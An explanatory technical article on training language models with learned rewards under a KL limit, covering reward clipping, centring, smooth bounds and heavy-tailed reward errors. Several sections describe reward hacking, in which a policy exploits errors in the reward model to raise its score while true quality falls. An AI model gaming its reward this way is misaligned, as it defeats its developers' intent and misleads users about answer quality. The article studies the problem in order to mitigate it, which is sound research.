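# Clipping learned rewards under a KL limit: what it guarantees and whether it is needed

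## How a policy is trained on a learned reward under a KL limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and developers then train the language model to score well. The scores are only estimates of what people want, and a language model trained to raise them without any limit can end up producing nonsense that scores highly. Developers therefore keep the trained model close to a fixed reference model, usually the one it started from, and measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They can also clip the rewards, which means capping the scores before this training starts. What the cap adds to the KL limit depends on how the scores arise and how the limit affects them.

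### From human comparisons to a learned reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They asked workers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, fitted a reward model to the choices (5,000 for tasks about style, 60,000 for summaries), and then trained GPT-2 to produce text with a high reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same approach to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, fitted a reward model to people's rankings of model outputs, and then trained the fine-tuned model against that reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter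 InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) simplifies the pipeline so that results about it can be proved. It considers one prompt with a finite set of possible responses, so a language model is a probability distribution over those responses, called a policy. The policy being trained, π, must stay close to a reference policy, π_ref. For each comparison, people see two responses drawn independently from a third distribution, the comparison distribution μ. Treating one prompt at a time assumes that the model can reach the best distribution for every prompt separately, and it leaves out how a reward model generalises from one prompt to another.

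The distributions μ and π_ref sometimes coincide, but the method does not require them to. In one set of runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons only on samples from the initial model, which was also their reference. In other runs, they kept collecting comparisons on samples from the policy as it changed. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons on samples from models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, and some on samples from models already trained with PPO.

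The standard account of how a person chooses between two responses is the Bradley–Terry model. A user has a utility u(y) for each response y, which Gölz and colleagues take to lie between 0 and 1. Faced with responses y and z, the user prefers y with probability

P(y beats z) = σ(β · (u(y) − u(z))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The number β is the preference sharpness. If the two utilities differ by 0.5, the user picks the better response 62% of the time with β = 1, about 92% with β = 5, and more than 99% with β = 10. Papers in this area often call β a temperature, which is confusing because a higher β means less randomness, the opposite of a higher temperature in physics.

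Reward learning uses the formula to infer rewards from observed choices. It finds the r that makes those choices most probable, which is the r that maximises the sum of ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. If every comparison came from one Bradley–Terry user, and there were enough of them, the result would be r(y) = β · u(y) + c for some constant c, so the scale of the reward would include the user's sharpness β. If y beats z in 80% of comparisons, the fitted rewards differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, but we cannot tell from the data whether this reflects a large difference in utility or a high β. Real data pool many users, who may disagree, and the single fitted reward then has to represent all of them.

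The constant c is arbitrary because the likelihood depends only on differences between rewards, which stay the same when the same number is added to every reward. Gölz and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward is unique up to such a shift, provided that every response wins at least one comparison against every other. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Ziegler and colleagues set a convention by normalising the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over responses from the initial model. Anyone who wants to cap rewards at a given number first needs a convention like this.

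### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that there are two responses and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. The order of the two distributions matters: swapping them gives 0.51.

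A policy that puts all its probability on the first response has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had given that response a probability of only 0.01, the divergence would have been ln 100, about 4.6 nats. In general, a policy that always produces y has a divergence of −ln π_ref(y). This divergence is larger for responses that the reference policy rarely produces, but it grows slowly. Making a response a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats, which is enough to confine the policy to a set of responses that the reference policy produces about once in 3,000 attempts.

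Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the usual procedure, which is to draw a response from the policy in training, compute its log-probability under that policy and under the reference, and take the difference. He reports that this type of KL penalty is the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

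Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It rewards variety in the outputs and keeps the policy in the range of responses where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent by holding the policy close to the reference model, because they asked people to judge only style.

### A budget or a penalty

There are two ways to impose the limit. The budget form looks for the policy with the highest expected learned reward among those with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ, where τ is the KL budget. The penalty form has no hard boundary and maximises

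E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses from π and λ is the price per nat. Training runs mostly use the penalty. Gölz and colleagues prefer the budget for their theory because it lets them compare methods on equal terms.

The penalty form has an exact solution:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the reference policy with each response weighted up or down by the exponential of its reward, hence the name exponential tilt. To see why it is optimal, put the formula for π_λ into the objective and rearrange. The objective becomes λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_λ.

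The same family of policies solves the budget form. For any positive λ, set τ to the divergence of π_λ. Any policy within that budget has a penalty no larger than that of π_λ, so if its expected reward were higher, its penalised reward would be higher too. That is impossible because π_λ maximises the penalised reward, so π_λ also solves the budget problem. Conversely, as λ falls from infinity, the divergence of π_λ rises continuously from zero towards its value when all the probability is on the response with the highest reward. Every τ below that value is therefore the divergence of some π_λ. Above it, the budget no longer binds and the matching λ is zero. Gölz and colleagues state this equivalence formally and describe it as standard.

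*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the budget problem has only one solution, the tilted reference whose divergence equals the budget. It also shows that a policy within the budget whose expected reward is ε below the best possible lies within ε/λ nats of the optimal policy. PPO reaches the optimum only approximately, so this bound is some reason to think the formula describes real trained policies, though a weak one when λ is small. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the tilted policy for a model in which each token depends on the ones before it, so the solution does not require tokens to be independent.

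The pairing of λ with τ holds only for a particular reward function. Doubling every reward leaves the budget solution unchanged but moves the penalty solution as if λ had been halved. With many prompts, a single λ controls the average divergence, not the divergence at each prompt. Even on a fixed task, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore used the penalty to enforce a budget. They raised the weight during training when the divergence was above target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per step.

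The papers use the letter β for two unrelated quantities. In the work on distortion by Gölz and colleagues, and in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, β is the sharpness of people's choices, which is a property of users. Ziegler and colleagues, like much of the applied literature, write β for the penalty weight λ, which the developer sets. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use it for 1/λ, so a larger β loosens the restraint in their notation but tightens it in Ziegler's. Gölz and colleagues also use β for a penalty weight in an appendix on direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons with no separate reward model. They note in a footnote that this β need not equal the Bradley–Terry parameter.

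### Three responses as the penalty weakens

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The tilt formula then gives the following policies.

| λ | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Expected learned reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
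| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Each row also gives the solution to a budget problem, with τ equal to the number in the last column. Adding 10 to all three rewards would change only the column of expected rewards, because the extra factor of exp(10/λ) appears in every term and cancels.

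B gains probability at first and then loses it, because the policy's average reward starts below B's reward and rises above it once C has gained enough probability. C has the highest reward but is still less likely than A at λ = 2. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the log-odds between two responses equal their log-odds under the reference policy plus the difference in reward divided by λ. C overtakes A only when λ falls below about 1.12. Above that value, the optimal policy gives A more probability than C even though A has the lower reward. This is a result of the trade-off set by the penalty, not an error in training.

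At λ = 0.25, each unit of reward multiplies the odds by e^4, or about 55. Halpern and colleagues point out that, as a result, errors that look minor in the reward model can become large errors in the policy when the tilt is strong.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy's learned reward rises while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where it means that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets the threshold for "poor" at the true reward of a base policy.

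Suppose, for example, that the learned reward for C in the table is wrong, and that the true utilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. Moving from the reference policy to the policy at λ = 0.5 then raises the expected learned reward from 0.50 to 1.59 but lowers the expected true utility from 0.60 to 0.30.

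## What reward clipping is, and why learned rewards need a bound

In the example with responses A, B and C, the wrong reward for C was only 2. The usual way of fitting rewards sets no upper limit, so the reward could have been 20 or 200, and the policy would then have favoured C even under a much heavier KL penalty. Reward clipping limits the scores used in policy training without changing the reward model.

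Two-sided clipping takes an interval from a to b and replaces every reward outside it with the nearest end:

clip(r, a, b) = max(a, min(r, b)).

The clipping width is C = b − a. With the interval from −5 to 5, a reward of 7 becomes 5, a reward of −12 becomes −5, and a reward of 3 is unchanged. One-sided clipping applies only the cap, min(r, b), so a bad response can still have an arbitrarily low reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried both forms, using min(r, 5) in some runs and clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean in others.

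Clipping is older than RLHF. Mnih and colleagues' 2015 Atari agent clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so that the same learning settings would work for games with very different scoring. Widely used PPO code later divided rewards by a running estimate of their spread and clipped the result, often at ±5 or ±10. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) calls clipping a standard way to stabilise reinforcement learning, citing the Atari work and the original PPO paper. In a game, a reward of zero means that the score did not change, so a limit of ±1 has a fixed meaning. A learned reward has no natural zero, and it can also become infinite in a way that a game score cannot.

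### How a fitted reward becomes infinite

The original Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert notes that it is common to write p as e^r, which lets the score r take any value, positive or negative.

Suppose that responses y and z are compared only with each other, and that y wins k of n comparisons. Let d be the difference in reward between them. The maximum-likelihood value of d is ln(k/(n − k)), which is 2.20 if y wins 9 out of 10. If y wins all 10, no finite d maximizes the likelihood, because the log-likelihood, 10 · ln σ(d), keeps rising towards zero as d grows. It is −0.067 at d = 5 and −0.0005 at d = 10.

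The user's actual preference is much more moderate. Gölz and colleagues take utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so the true log-odds that y beats z, β · (u(y) − u(z)), cannot exceed β. The same limit holds when many users with different utilities answer, because each prefers y with a probability between σ(−β) and σ(β), so the average probability is also in that range. With β = 2, a user who values y at 1 and z at 0 picks y 88% of the time. Even so, y wins all ten comparisons with probability 0.28, and the gap fitted to the data is then infinite, although the true gap is 2. With β = 5, y wins all ten with probability 0.94.

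Other comparisons can keep the gap finite. If z beats a response w and w beats y, even once each, the fit must give some weight to those results, so it cannot push y infinitely far above z. The gap is infinite only when no chain of wins leads from z back to y. Such chains are rare in preference data for language models, where most responses appear in only one or a few comparisons.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which a single comparison makes the gap between two learned rewards infinite. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Whichever option wins that single comparison gets a fitted reward infinitely far above the other's. The third option wins with probability 0.27, and a policy trained to maximise the fitted reward then always chooses it, even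 though its true reward is 0.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the fitted reward converges to the true one if the comparison distribution stays fixed while the number of comparisons grows without limit, so the infinities are a problem of finite data. However, for any sample size above 500, they construct a case with three options where the fitted reward has at least a 0.09 probability of predicting new comparisons arbitrarily worse than the true reward does. One pair in this case is so rare that people are likely to compare it at most once. Real data resemble this when coverage is uneven, as it nearly always is for free text.

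In practice, reward models are neural networks, and their outputs stay finite because training stops. Once the reward gap for a perfect record reaches d, the gradient that widens it is proportional to 1 − σ(d), or roughly e^(−d). If nothing else limits the gap, it grows about as fast as the logarithm of the number of training steps. The size of the reward then depends on both what people preferred and when the developer stopped training. A network also shares parameters between responses, which can moderate a score or spread an inflated one to similar texts.

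### Centring the reward

A cap at 5 has no definite effect until the rewards have a fixed zero point. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that any non-linear transformation of the reward, including clipping, is sensitive to the arbitrary constant for each prompt. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a cap at 1.5 changes only C's reward. If all three rewards are 10 higher, the same cap reduces them all to 1.5, and the optimal policy is the reference policy.

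Rewards can be centred by subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. The unknown constant cancels, and a response with centred reward c beats the reference with probability σ(c), according to the reward model. A cap at 2 therefore gives the same reward to all responses that beat the reference more than 88% of the time, and a cap at 5 raises that threshold to 99.3%. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before RLHF and used an estimate of the 85th percentile reward. An error in the reference reward shifts the whole clipping interval for that prompt. Fu and colleagues average over ten reference responses by default, although a single one worked about as well in their runs.

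Subtracting the mean reward of a batch needs no extra responses, but it does not remove each prompt's own constant. Suppose one prompt has responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and another has responses with rewards of 10, 11 and 12. The overall mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 5.1, so clipping at one standard deviation keeps rewards between 0.9 and 11.1. This makes the two worst responses to the first prompt almost equal, and also the two best responses to the second, although people's preferences are the same in both cases. A running mean also moves with the policy. As training raises the average reward, the clipping interval rises too, so the cap limits how far a response can stand out from its batch but not how far rewards can climb over the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues took the mean over responses from the initial model, which avoids this drift but still mixes prompts.

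The third option is to measure from the highest reward and raise any reward more than a set width below it to a floor. This never creates a tie between the best response and one close behind it. But nobody can find the highest reward over all possible texts, and the method depends on that reward being right. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a fourth response has a mistaken reward of 50, a width of 5 raises A, B and C to a floor of 45, so they tie. Centring on A and capping at 5 would have kept their rewards distinct and reduced the mistaken reward to 5.

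If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the preference sharpness β suggests how wide the clipping interval should be. For a single Bradley–Terry user, every true reward is within β of the reward of any reference response. Clipping centred rewards to the interval from −β to β therefore leaves a correct reward unchanged and never moves a wrong one further from the truth. When the zero point is the true maximum, a width of β is enough. A well-placed cap thus removes scores that no such user could have produced. However, developers do not know β for their users, so they cannot use it to set the width directly.

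However, clipping does not fix errors in the ranking. In the example by Zhu and colleagues, suppose that the third option wins its only comparison, the reference policy gives each option a probability of one third, and λ = 1. Without clipping, the policy puts all its probability on the third option, whose true reward is 0. Clipping to within 1 of the first option's reward gives the three options probabilities of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The expected true reward rises to 0.24, still below the reference policy's 0.33. Clipping to within 1 of the highest reward instead would also have made the first two options' rewards equal, even though 1,000 comparisons distinguish them.

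### What a bound does to the optimal policy

With a KL penalty, the effect of a bound follows from the exponential tilt. If all rewards lie between a and a + C, then every factor exp(r(y)/λ) lies between exp(a/λ) and exp((a + C)/λ). So does the normalising number Z, because it is the average of these factors under the reference policy. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−C/λ) ≤ π_λ(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(C/λ).

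A response's probability can rise or fall by at most a factor of exp(C/λ), however wrong its reward is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) state this bound for rewards between 0 and a maximum R in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* Before learning begins, they use it to discard policies that depart further from the reference, since these cannot be optimal.

A bound on the KL divergence follows if we imagine switching on the reward gradually. Let the policy respond to s · r(y) in place of r(y), and let s rise from 0 to 1. The divergence starts at zero and grows at the rate s · Var(r)/λ², where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the policy at that point. A quantity confined to an interval of length C has a variance of at most C²/4. Adding up s · C²/(4λ²) from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

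KL(π_λ ‖ π_ref) ≤ C²/(8λ²).

The rewards of A, B and C span a width of 2. At λ = 1 the bound is 0.5 nats and the actual divergence was 0.30. At λ = 0.25 the bound is 8 nats and the actual divergence was 2.02, so the bound becomes looser as the penalty weakens.

Both bounds depend only on the ratio C/λ, so a cap that looks strict may permit almost anything if λ is small. For a width of 5, the bounds are as follows.

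| λ | C/λ | Largest change in a response's probability | C²/(8λ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | factor of 148 | 3.1 nats |
| 0.05 | 100 | factor of 2.7 × 10^43 | 1,250 nats |

The limit in the first row is a real restriction. In the second row, the bound on probabilities gives a tighter limit on the divergence than the quadratic formula does. The divergence is the average of ln(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)), so it cannot exceed C/λ, which is 100 nats here. But a policy that always produces the same 100-token text has a divergence of 100 nats if the reference policy gives that text an average log-probability of −1 nat per token, so the guarantee would allow the policy to collapse onto a single answer.

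Such small penalty weights are realistic, since Fu and colleagues used weights between 0.01 and 0.1 in the runs where they tested a ceiling on the reward. At λ = 0.05, even a reward between 0 and 1 allows a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. The width would have to be 0.25 to bring the largest factor back down to 148.

If bounded rewards help at these weights, the bounds above do not explain why. Fu and colleagues hypothesise that the reason involves the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward the policy will receive. In their account, very large rewards vary more and are harder to predict, and the critic's errors make the policy updates too aggressive. This fits their observation that reward hacking did not appear with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. But GRPO also rescales rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the critic.

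A one-sided cap at b limits how much more likely a response can become, but not how much less likely. Let m be the average capped reward under the reference policy. Because the exponential function is convex, Z is at least exp(m/λ), so no response can become more likely by more than a factor of exp((b − m)/λ). For reward hacking, this upper limit matters more than a lower one, since the harm comes from bad responses that the policy produces too often. However, a good response with a mistakenly low reward can still almost disappear from the policy.

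### The effect under a fixed budget

Under a fixed KL budget, the scale of the rewards does not matter, so the width C has no meaning on its own. A developer could clip rewards to a width of 5, divide them by 100 and still get the same policy. The policy depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, which clipping changes. Clipping's most drastic effect is to give all responses above the cap the same reward.

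With a KL budget of 0.30 nats and no clipping, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 28%, 38% and 34%. Capping rewards at 1 ties B and C and changes the probabilities to 22%, 58.5% and 19.5%. C is still more likely than it was under the reference policy, but B is three times as likely as C, as it was under that policy. Tied responses always keep their relative odds from the reference policy because the exponential tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

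With a larger budget, the policy can move all the probability onto B and C, in the proportion of three to one. The divergence is then 0.92 nats, and any budget beyond that does not increase the clipped reward. With an unclipped reward, the policy could keep increasing its reward by moving probability to C until the divergence reached 2.30 nats.

Clipping can also leave the policy unchanged. With only two responses and a binding KL budget, the rewards affect the policy only through their order. A gap of 0.1 and a gap of 1,000 lead to the same policy, and so does a cap between the two rewards, because it shrinks the gap without closing it. Under a budget, the cap helps only when differences among the other responses' rewards would otherwise have little effect next to the inflated reward, or when it gives the inflated response the same reward as better ones.

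### Smooth bounds and the log-sigmoid

Hard clipping leaves rewards unchanged up to the cap and removes all differences above it. Smooth functions flatten gradually, so they keep the ranking. Fu and colleagues recommend the sigmoid of the centred reward, σ(c), which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the probability, according to the reward model, that the response beats the reference response. They also tested the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(c), which runs from −1 to 1. It equals 2σ(2c) − 1, so it flattens sooner than σ(c) because the input is doubled.

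Wang and colleagues derive a function with only an upper bound from a goal for the policy. They call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response. They then ask for the distribution of the reference policy's responses given that the response is good, which is proportional to π_ref(y) · σ(c). To adjust the strength of the effect, they raise σ(c) to the power 1/λ. Comparing this with the exponential tilt shows that the reward must be

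ln σ(c) = −ln(1 + e^(−c)).

This log-sigmoid approaches 0 for very good responses and is close to c for very bad ones, so it has no lower bound. At λ = 1, the probability of a response can rise by a factor of at most 1 divided by the average of σ(c) under the reference policy. If the reference policy's responses beat the reference response 30% of the time on average, the maximum factor is about 3.3.

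Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses that beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person might hardly notice a difference between them, but at λ = 1 the raw reward multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies them by about 1.01. The table also covers the other functions and two poor responses, which beat the reference 0.1% and 1% of the time.

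| Reward | Range | Factor for 99.9% over 99% | Factor for 1% over 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, unclipped | unbounded | 10 | 10 |
| min(c, 5) | up to 5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| clip(c, −5, 5) | −5 to 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| σ(c) | 0 to 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| tanh(c) | −1 to 1 | 1.0002 | 1.0002 |
| ln σ(c) | up to 0 | 1.01 | 10 |

Setting λ = 0.05 raises every factor to the power of 20. For the two good responses, the factor becomes 1.2 with the log-sigmoid, about 3,300 with the cap at 5, and about 10^20 with the raw reward.

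The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, which is useful when developers add several rewards together. In another example by Wang and colleagues, one response beats its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Both responses have the same total raw reward, but the log-sigmoid favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8, because an excellent score on one property cannot make up for a poor score on the other.

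Fu and colleagues support the sigmoid with a theorem about variance. Suppose the policy receives a reward of 1 with probability σ(c) and 0 otherwise. Replacing this random reward with σ(c) itself leaves the average gradient unchanged and gives the lowest variance possible among rewards whose average is σ(c). Because the theorem compares only these rewards, it gives no reason to prefer the sigmoid to hard clipping or to the log-sigmoid.

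Centring rewards matters as much for smooth functions as for a hard cap. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at zero but only 0.007 at 5, so if a prompt's rewards all lie near 5, the policy learns almost nothing from their differences.

Min-max scaling, (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), also produces rewards between 0 and 1, but for fixed r_min and r_max it only rescales them. It doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL budget, and under a KL penalty it is equivalent to multiplying λ by r_max − r_min. Fu and colleagues argue that linear transformations like this are pointless with GRPO, which already normalises rewards. Clipping and the sigmoid are non-linear, so normalisation does not undo them.

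### Other operations called clipping

PPO has its own clipping step, which acts on the ratio of an output's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy before the update. When this ratio leaves the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, PPO removes the incentive to push it further. The ratio is measured against the previous policy rather than the reference policy, so changes can accumulate. With ε = 0.2, an output whose probability grows by the full 20% in each of 100 updates ends up more than 80 million times as likely. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, add ratio clipping to direct preference optimisation and note the same limitation. The method's implicit reward, λ · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), can still grow without bound because the clip constrains only the change per step.

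Developers also clip the log-ratio ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) used to estimate the KL penalty, since a few extreme samples can make the estimate very noisy. This can work against the purpose of reward clipping. Once a response's log-ratio passes the threshold, making the response even more likely adds nothing to its penalty, which weakens the restraint on the policy. Tang and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off. A low threshold reduces sampling error but changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data does not remove.

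Clipping advantages is closer to clipping rewards. The advantage measures how much better an output did than the critic predicted, so limiting it reduces the influence of an unusually high reward on a single update. But the critic's prediction rises as the policy improves, so the reward at which clipping starts rises too. Gradient clipping shrinks an update when its overall size exceeds a set value. Fu and colleagues applied it to the policy in all their PPO runs, including those with raw rewards. Gradient clipping makes training steadier, but it doesn't reduce the policy's incentive to produce responses with inflated rewards.

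## Why a KL limit alone does not stop reward hacking, and what a cap adds

Suppose that the reference policy produces a certain worthless response once in a million attempts, and that the reward model gives it a reward of 100 and every other response a reward of 0. Under a KL budget of 1 nat, the optimal policy produces that response 9.5% of the time. Raising a response's probability from q to p, while shrinking all the others in proportion, has a divergence of

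p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which comes to 1 nat when q is one in a million and p is 0.095. The mistake adds about 9.5 to the expected learned reward, or about 0.48 if the developer caps rewards at 5.

The cap doesn't change the policy here, because all the other responses have equal rewards. It does change the policy if the other rewards are correct and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without a cap, the worthless response still gets about 9.5% of the probability, and the average quality of the other responses rises by only 0.12. With a cap at 5, the worthless response gets 0.04%, and the average quality of the others rises by 1.41.

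A KL limit is weak against rare responses because the KL divergence needed to produce them depends on the logarithm of their probability. The table gives the highest probability that a single response can reach at a KL divergence of 1 nat and at the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in one experiment.

| Reference probability | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 8 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 100% |
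| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 42% |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 31% |

Each nat of KL can raise the probability of a rare response by roughly 1/ln(1/q), where q is its probability under the reference model. If the response has reward r, this adds about r/ln(1/q) to the expected reward. If the largest reward errors grow faster than ln(1/q) as responses become rarer, the rarest errors add the most expected reward per nat. Under a cap, r stops growing while ln(1/q) keeps increasing, so the rarest errors add the least.

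### Heavy-tailed rewards

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when the rarest mistakes dominate. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A language model with a limited output length has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

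Their first theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any number M and any positive KL limit, some policy within the limit has an expected reward above M. The proof raises the probability of responses with reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses then contribute at least c to the expected reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

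The next table compares a power-law tail, P(X > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), for c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with the power law | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

Light tails rule this out. The formula behind the exponential tilt implies that any policy within a budget τ satisfies

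E[r(y)] ≤ λτ + λ · ln Z for every positive λ,

where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under the reference policy. If the reward is light-tailed, Z is finite once λ is large enough, so the expected reward has a finite limit. For normal rewards with standard deviation s, the best choice of λ limits the gain to s · √(2τ), which is where the 1.41 in the opening example comes from. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every λ. The tilted policy then does not exist, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

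To apply the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its reward. A policy that picks one token at a time can reproduce the resulting distribution exactly, because the reward depends only on the finished text. So if true utility is light-tailed and errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous learned reward but almost no divergence from the reference policy and about the same utility as it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

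The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that with a fixed penalty weight, both the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow, and utility might grow with them. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. They argue that once the expected reward is large, making hacks more extreme and sacrificing the quality of other responses raises the reward more, at the same divergence, than hacking less often does. This argument rests on a toy model, and they offer no proof.

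### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues prove a favourable result for light-tailed errors, under strong assumptions. Suppose the learned reward is true utility V plus an error X, V and X are both light-tailed and independent under the reference policy, and V has no upper limit. Then expected utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weight λ falls to zero.

The tilt multiplies probabilities by exp((X + V)/λ), which splits into exp(X/λ) and exp(V/λ). Because X and V are independent, the distribution of V shifts exactly as it would if V were the reward, and the error adds to the divergence without affecting V. This argument holds only if Z stays finite as λ falls, which is true of normal tails but not of exponential ones. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the same argument shows that expected utility moves towards its maximum.

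Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues construct a case where quality, V, is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet very high learned rewards come almost entirely from responses of middling quality, because only those have errors. As the reward threshold rises, the expected quality of the responses above it approaches 1, because responses near the top of the middling range need a smaller error to pass. The paper gives this limit as 0, but its conclusion still holds, since quality stops improving even though much better responses exist.

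Another way to optimise is to keep only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the difference between the goal and the measure, and distinguishes cases where further optimisation is useless from cases where it is harmful. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar result for independent errors. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of utility, expected utility returns to its original average as the threshold rises. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, expected utility grows without limit.

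*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that quality and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and quality has the larger variance, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold, whatever their correlation. For example, if they are uncorrelated and the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, expected quality is about 80% of the threshold. The paper also gives a heavy-tailed example in which large errors mostly belong to poor responses, so expected quality falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter: doubling the threshold divides expected quality by 4 when the tail exponent is 3, and by 16 when it is 5. The harm therefore depends on which responses have the large errors, as well as on how heavy the tail is.

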